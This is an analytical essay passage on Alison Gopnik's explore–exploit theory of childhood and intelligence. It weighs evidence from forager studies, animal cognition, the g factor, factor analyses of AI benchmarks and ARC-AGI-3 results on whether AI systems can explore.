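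Two field studies in 2002 tested whether the same is true of human foragers. In *Selection for Delayed Maturity*, Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe paid Hadza people in Tanzania to dig for tubers, shoot arrows at a target and climb baobab trees. Hadza women spend far more time digging than men do, but the men were equally efficient at it. Young people who had spent years at boarding school did no worse at digging or archery than those who had lived in the bush all their lives.

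Douglas Bird and Rebecca Bliege Bird studied children on Mer, an island in the Torres Strait, in *Constraints on Knowing or Constraints on Growing?* The children caught up with adults sooner at fishing than at collecting shellfish, probably because collecting shellfish depends more on size and strength. Fishing there is hard to learn and collecting shellfish is easy, so if learning held children back, they should have caught up at collecting shellfish first.

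These results count against the idea that foraging skills need a 15-year apprenticeship, though perhaps not for every skill. Michael Gurven, Kaplan and Maguin Gutierrez found in 2006 that Tsimane hunters in Bolivia kept improving for at least a decade after reaching adult size. This suggests that hunting is very hard to learn, but it also shows that much of the learning happens after childhood.

Gopnik can accept the results from the Hadza and Mer because she thinks children learn general things about how the world works, not particular techniques. The boarders who missed practice at digging still had a childhood in which to learn those general things. This also makes her theory harder to test, since nobody can compare ordinary adults with people who never had the chance to explore.

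Other explanations start from the number of people who look after a human child. Sarah Hrdy, Kristen Hawkes and Michael Tomasello suggest, in different ways, that children had to become good at understanding and engaging several carers, and that carers had to become good at cooperating. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that skills and institutions learned from others sustain both the large brain and the slow childhood.

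A simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* supports a link between long childhoods and culture. Larger brains went with longer juvenile periods among simulated species that learned mostly from others (a correlation of 0.17), but with shorter ones among species that learned mostly by themselves (−0.53). These results are weak evidence against a theory about individual exploration, because the model used the chance of learning from other adults as a stand-in for the length of childhood and so could not have shown a long childhood spent exploring alone.

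Most of these explanations are compatible. Gopnik expects that childhood, brain size, care and culture all drove one another. Her distinctive claim is that a child's mind is better than an adult's at some things because it is worse at others. We can't test that claim by measuring the length of childhood or the size of the brain, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments with children and the few animal studies in which the young do better than adults.

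### Elders and the third intelligence

Gopnik has since added old age to the theory. In a 2023 talk at NYU, *Three Ages and Three Intelligences: Explore-Exploit-Care*, she argued that care and teaching need abilities that conflict with those needed for exploitation. She also suggested that early hardship, a sign that care is scarce, may make children switch to exploiting sooner. Wonderfest's *Three Ages and Three Intelligences* (2025) replaced "care" with "empower".

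She takes "empowerment" from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An abstract from UC Irvine (2024) explains that an agent seeking empowerment gets its reward from the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, whether or not the outcomes are good. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

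Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Gopnik gives the example of a baby whose foot is tied by a ribbon to a mobile. Suppose the baby kicks half the time, and the mobile moves only when the baby kicks. Knowing whether the baby kicked then removes all the uncertainty about whether the mobile moves, which is 1 bit. If the mobile does the opposite one time in ten, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits, and if someone unties the ribbon, it falls to zero. A xylophone with eight bars, each with its own note, offers up to 3 bits, while a machine that hands out sweets whatever the baby does offers none.

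Empowerment gives a precise meaning to the pleasure children take in making things happen. According to a 2024 lecture abstract on Underline, it is the reward that drives children's exploration, and the role of elders is to help less capable people gain it. Adults seem to care about empowerment too, so it does not neatly separate them from children. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) report that both children and adults respond to how controllable and how variable outcomes are when they choose what to try.

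Gopnik treats care as a form of intelligence because it is hard to do well. She said in PsychTalks' *Do we ever stop being curious?* (2026) that a carer has to work out what will help someone else reach their own goals, without expecting anything in return, and decide how much independence to allow a teenager or an elderly parent.

There is good evidence that grandmothers help children survive and grow. Hawkes and colleagues found that when a Hadza mother was nursing a new baby, the weight her older children gained depended on how much time their grandmother spent foraging. Like women, female orcas can live for decades after they stop breeding. Older females tend to lead the group when salmon are scarce, and young orcas are more likely to die in the two years after losing a grandmother. Biologists have found that females of several other toothed whale species, including short-finned pilot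 whales, also live past menopause, although Gopnik told PsychTalks that orcas are the only mammals besides humans with grandmothers past menopause.

It is less clear that any of this takes a third kind of intelligence. Digging tubers is skilled, goal-directed work, and leading a group to a remembered feeding ground relies on what one already knows. Both are exploitation for someone else's benefit. To show that care conflicts with exploitation, researchers would need to find that people who become better carers become worse at pursuing their own goals.

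### A general factor in animals

Some research on animals counts against Gopnik's conclusion. If different forms of intelligence traded off strongly, animals that did well on some tests should tend to do badly on others. In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed studies that gave several tests to the same animals. They concluded that the results from rodents and primates were consistent with a general factor like the g factor in people, but called for further tests of whether this factor measured intelligence. In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland had found a similar pattern across 62 primate species. Species with more reports of innovation also had more reports of social learning, tool use and deception.

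Other researchers think the factor is weak or misleading. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of only about 0.19. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues that abilities often evolve separately, and cites the New Caledonian crow, which is outstanding with tools but apparently not at cooperating or learning from others.

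A strong trade-off would produce a negative correlation, not a weak positive one. Gopnik could reply in two ways. First, most tests reward an animal for getting food, so they may measure several kinds of exploitation and very little exploration. Second, healthy animals may do better at everything, which could hide a trade-off within each animal, just as a large bee colony can have more scouts and more workers than a small one. But the second reply accepts that some animals are better all round, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

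Van Schaik and colleagues even use the link between long care and large brains to argue for general abilities. They reason that a larger brain is more likely to evolve if the same abilities help an animal feed itself, raise its young and avoid predators.

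## Tests of general ability in people and AI systems

The evidence for a general factor is much stronger in people than in other animals. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on quite different mental tests all correlated positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to do better than average at puzzles about shapes. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and sets of tests. They summarise it with the first principal component, which is the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between people. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it usually captures 40–60% of that variation.

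The negative correlations that a strong trade-off would produce are rare. But a positive correlation does not reveal its own cause.

### One number without one ability

Psychologists have several explanations of the g factor that don't assume a single underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent elements of the mind. Suppose there are 100 elements and each test uses a random 50. Two tests then share 25 elements on average, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 55% of the differences between people. Real data show the same pattern, which Thomson's model produces without a general ability.

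Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is more specific about what the tests share. Many tests require people to control their attention and hold information in mind, so a weakness in one of these processes can lower scores on all of those tests.

In the mutualism account, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who knows more words understands more explanations, and a child who reasons better works out the meanings of more words. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one's final level is its starting level plus 30% of the other's final level. If the starting levels are independent and vary equally, the two final levels have a correlation of 0.55. If the 30% is subtracted instead of added, the correlation is −0.55. Gopnik's claim about exploring and exploiting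 resembles this second case, in which each ability holds the other back.

These accounts make it more plausible that general intelligence, like life, will turn out to be many separate processes, as Gopnik says. But they do not invalidate the ranking. Krakauer notes that g strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, and it can do so whatever produces it.

### Gopnik and Cowen on IQ

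Gopnik also objects that IQ tests leave out exploration or even penalise it. When Tyler Cowen raised the subject on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025, she said that IQ is mostly about how well people do at school, and that this is in many respects in tension with being good at exploring the world. She added that people with flatter priors, who give unlikely ideas more of a chance, would probably do worse on an IQ test.

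For example, if a number series begins 2, 4, 8, the expected answer is usually 16, because the numbers double. But 14 also fits, if the gap grows by 2 each time. Someone who used the second rule would get no marks for a reasonable idea.

Cowen replied that openness correlates positively with IQ. Openness is one of the five broad traits in a standard model of personality, and includes imagination and intellectual curiosity. Gopnik did not dispute the correlation. She said that personality research also treats loose categories as if they were real things, and that the whole discussion of IQ is "very orthogonal" to studying how children learn. But she had just made a prediction about IQ scores, so evidence about them is relevant.

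Cowen's evidence is only weak evidence against Gopnik's prediction. Researchers usually measure openness with questionnaires, and a person can enjoy new ideas without being willing to lose anything to test them. A better test would give the same adults an IQ test and a game like the learning trap, where players can lose rewards by trying a doubtful block. If Gopnik is right, people with high IQs should fall into the trap more often. The researchers would also need to measure how well people explore separately from how much they explore.

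Even a clear result in adults would not settle the claim about childhood. Suppose three children score 6, 7 and 8 for exploring and 1, 2 and 3 for exploiting, while three adults score 1, 2 and 3 for exploring and 6, 7 and 8 for exploiting. Within each age group, the better explorers are also the better exploiters, and the correlation is +1, but across all six people it is −0.81. Cowen could therefore be right about adults while Gopnik is right about how children differ from them. IQ scores can't show this difference because they compare each person with others of the same age, so an average four-year-old and an average 35-year-old both score 100.

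In this example, one scale ranks the adults perfectly and another ranks the children, but ranking all six people requires deciding how much exploring should count. This matters less for AGI, which can be defined by adult ability. Krakauer cites a definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that requires a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That target makes sense even if four-year-olds are better than adults at something else.

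### One factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers can analyse AI models in the same way, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as a mental test. One factor usually accounts for a larger share of the differences in scores than it does in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds almost 70%, with signs of up to two smaller factors. Krakauer's figure is 90%, but it comes from only 19 models and 5 benchmarks.

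The number of factors depends partly on the models and tests researchers choose. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest factor, accounted for 33% of the variation the benchmarks shared and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size.

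Differences in size and age can make some AI models better than others across all tests. Among children aged 2 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, which doesn't show that they depend on a common ability. AI models also improve on most tests as companies make them larger and train them on more data. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark. After removing this trend, Krakauer found that one factor still explained 77% of the remaining variation, so steady progress over time only partly explains why scores on different benchmarks are correlated.

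Shared training data could account for much of the rest. Most language models learn from overlapping internet text, and developers tune them for the same well-known tests. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) add in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that test material can leak into the training data. A developer with more money can raise many scores at once, even if the abilities behind them are separate. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) accordingly calls the analogy with human test-takers mathematical rather than cognitive.

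Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by removing the general factor from the benchmark scores. Seven of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were then negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. This result is mostly arithmetic, so it gives Gopnik little support. The factor gave all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is then above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on all five tests, the average correlation must be −0.25, whether or not any abilities conflict.

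Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions were still correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53). Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised, citing a fall in the general factor's share from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later group contained just four models, and the share stayed above 90% when Krakauer added models one at a time to a single growing sample.

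These analyses can't reveal much about abilities that the benchmarks leave out. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that the factor explained almost all the variation on two broad collections of tasks, but less on tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions. In most of the tests in these analyses, the model answers a question and is scored on its answer. It doesn't have to decide what it needs to find out, or give up anything to find it.

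### From mazes to games without instructions

Gopnik's group tried to compare children and AI systems directly in *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020). Children used a controller to move through mazes in DeepMind Lab, a video-game world that researchers also use to train AI agents. They first explored a maze freely, then searched for a gummy in one with the same layout. The children who explored least saw about 22% of the maze and later took 95 steps on average to find the gummy, while those who explored most saw up to 71% and took 66.

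The researchers compared the children's moves with a simple search rule, which follows each new path to a dead end and then returns to the most recent untried path. The children's choices matched the rule 90% of the time when exploring and 96% when searching. Kosoy and colleagues expected most AI agents trained by reward to search less systematically, since these agents usually have to stumble on something interesting before they learn to revisit it. But they had not yet measured this, and their results from the children were preliminary.

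Large language models have since become the main subject of such comparisons. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists exploration among the abilities the games test, along with modelling how the game works and setting goals.

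The scoring creates an explore–exploit trade-off. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) gives the basic formula as (H/A)², where H is the median number of actions that people needed and A is the number the model took. A model that takes twice the human median gets 25%. *VISTA* (2026) explains that unfinished levels earn nothing and later levels count for more. A model therefore has to explore enough to understand the game, but every unnecessary experiment lowers its score. This rule would have penalized the youngest children in Liquin and Gopnik's study, who learned the most about the blocks but won the fewest stickers.

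In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By November the best models scored close to 100%. The table shows some of the results that ARC Prize lists. In the two older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model has to find a rule that fits a few fixed examples, so it doesn't need to collect its own evidence.

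| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The results for GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small support Gopnik's warning about general scores. Both models do very well when someone else has chosen the evidence and very badly when they have to find it themselves. The two newest models do well in both situations.

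Some of the improvement comes from the software around the model, known as the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes that a model selects, while another version also keeps the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's low score largely to the loss of this reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies.

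The choice of harness still affects the newest models' scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The higher scores are the relevant ones for testing Gopnik's claim, because an explorer who forgets why she tried something will learn little from the result, and the children in the experiments could remember what they had done.

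Other research helps separate exploration from the other skills the games require. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Google's Gemini completed seven of eight levels when it had the rules, but only two when it had to discover them. But when the researchers rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level without instructions, which suggests that reading the grids had been a large part of the difficulty.

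*Explore Before You Solve* raises a different doubt, arguing that simple strategies without intelligent exploration could solve all 25 public games. This weakens the evidence from those games, though solving a game eventually is easier than solving it in as few actions as a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, on a separate set of unpublished games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by blind trial and error.

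### Libraries and explorers

Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to see large AI models as minds. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and colleagues including the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans argued that these models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. When Cowen pointed out that GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test, she asked whether he or the Berkeley library knew more. A library contains more information than any professor, but people don't consider it a better economist.

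Cowen objected that newer models reason their way to answers that nobody has written down. Gopnik replied that the models have learned patterns of reasoning from text, much as a child learns a procedure for multiplication, and then apply them to new cases. She said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and discovered something new about the world. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she also said a system would change her mind if it could "go out and explore the actual external world autonomously" and revise what it thought as a result.

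Making new discoveries and exploring the world are separate tests. AI has passed the first in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any one line is removed, some set of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

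A library can't do this, so the comparison with libraries no longer covers everything the models do. Gopnik could reply that the models are still recombining human ideas, but most human mathematicians do the same. A system can pass on what people know and also search for something new. Her second test is harder to pass with mathematics, because a proof requires no contact with the external world.

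The interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 come closer to what Gopnik asked for. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a program describing how each game works, check its predictions against what happened, and revise the program when the predictions were wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method scored about 99% on the public games. The models gathered evidence and changed their working theories, which is much of what she asked for.

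But the models did so in small artificial worlds that respond immediately, using a procedure that people had designed. The method left the models' underlying settings unchanged, so they kept what they learned only in their programs and notes. A two-year-old explores the physical world without such a procedure and keeps much of what she learns. Gopnik told Cowen that robotics still lags far behind language models for this reason.

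Models do much worse at open-ended research, where goals are vague and experiments take time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, which resembles a search with too little exploration. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which shows that a single score can leave out a lot about a model's abilities.

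### A current weakness or a permanent limit

These failures support the claim that current models explore poorly in open-ended research. Gopnik's case against AGI depends on the much stronger claim that no system could be very good at both exploring and exploiting. Poor results from today's models can't establish that, and they can go out of date quickly. A few months before models reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, their scores looked like good evidence that they could not explore.

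The table of ARC scores is also a rough check on whether the two abilities conflict. If learning to explore made a model worse at using evidence it already had, scores on the first two benchmarks should have fallen as scores on the third rose. All three rose between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, which is evidence against a strong conflict in machines, at least for puzzles.

GPT-6.2's performance does not rule out a weaker trade-off, because the model may have had more computing power and a better harness, and extra resources can hide one. To test this, researchers could train two versions of a model with the same size and budget, reward only one for exploring, and see whether it becomes worse at tasks where exploring doesn't help.
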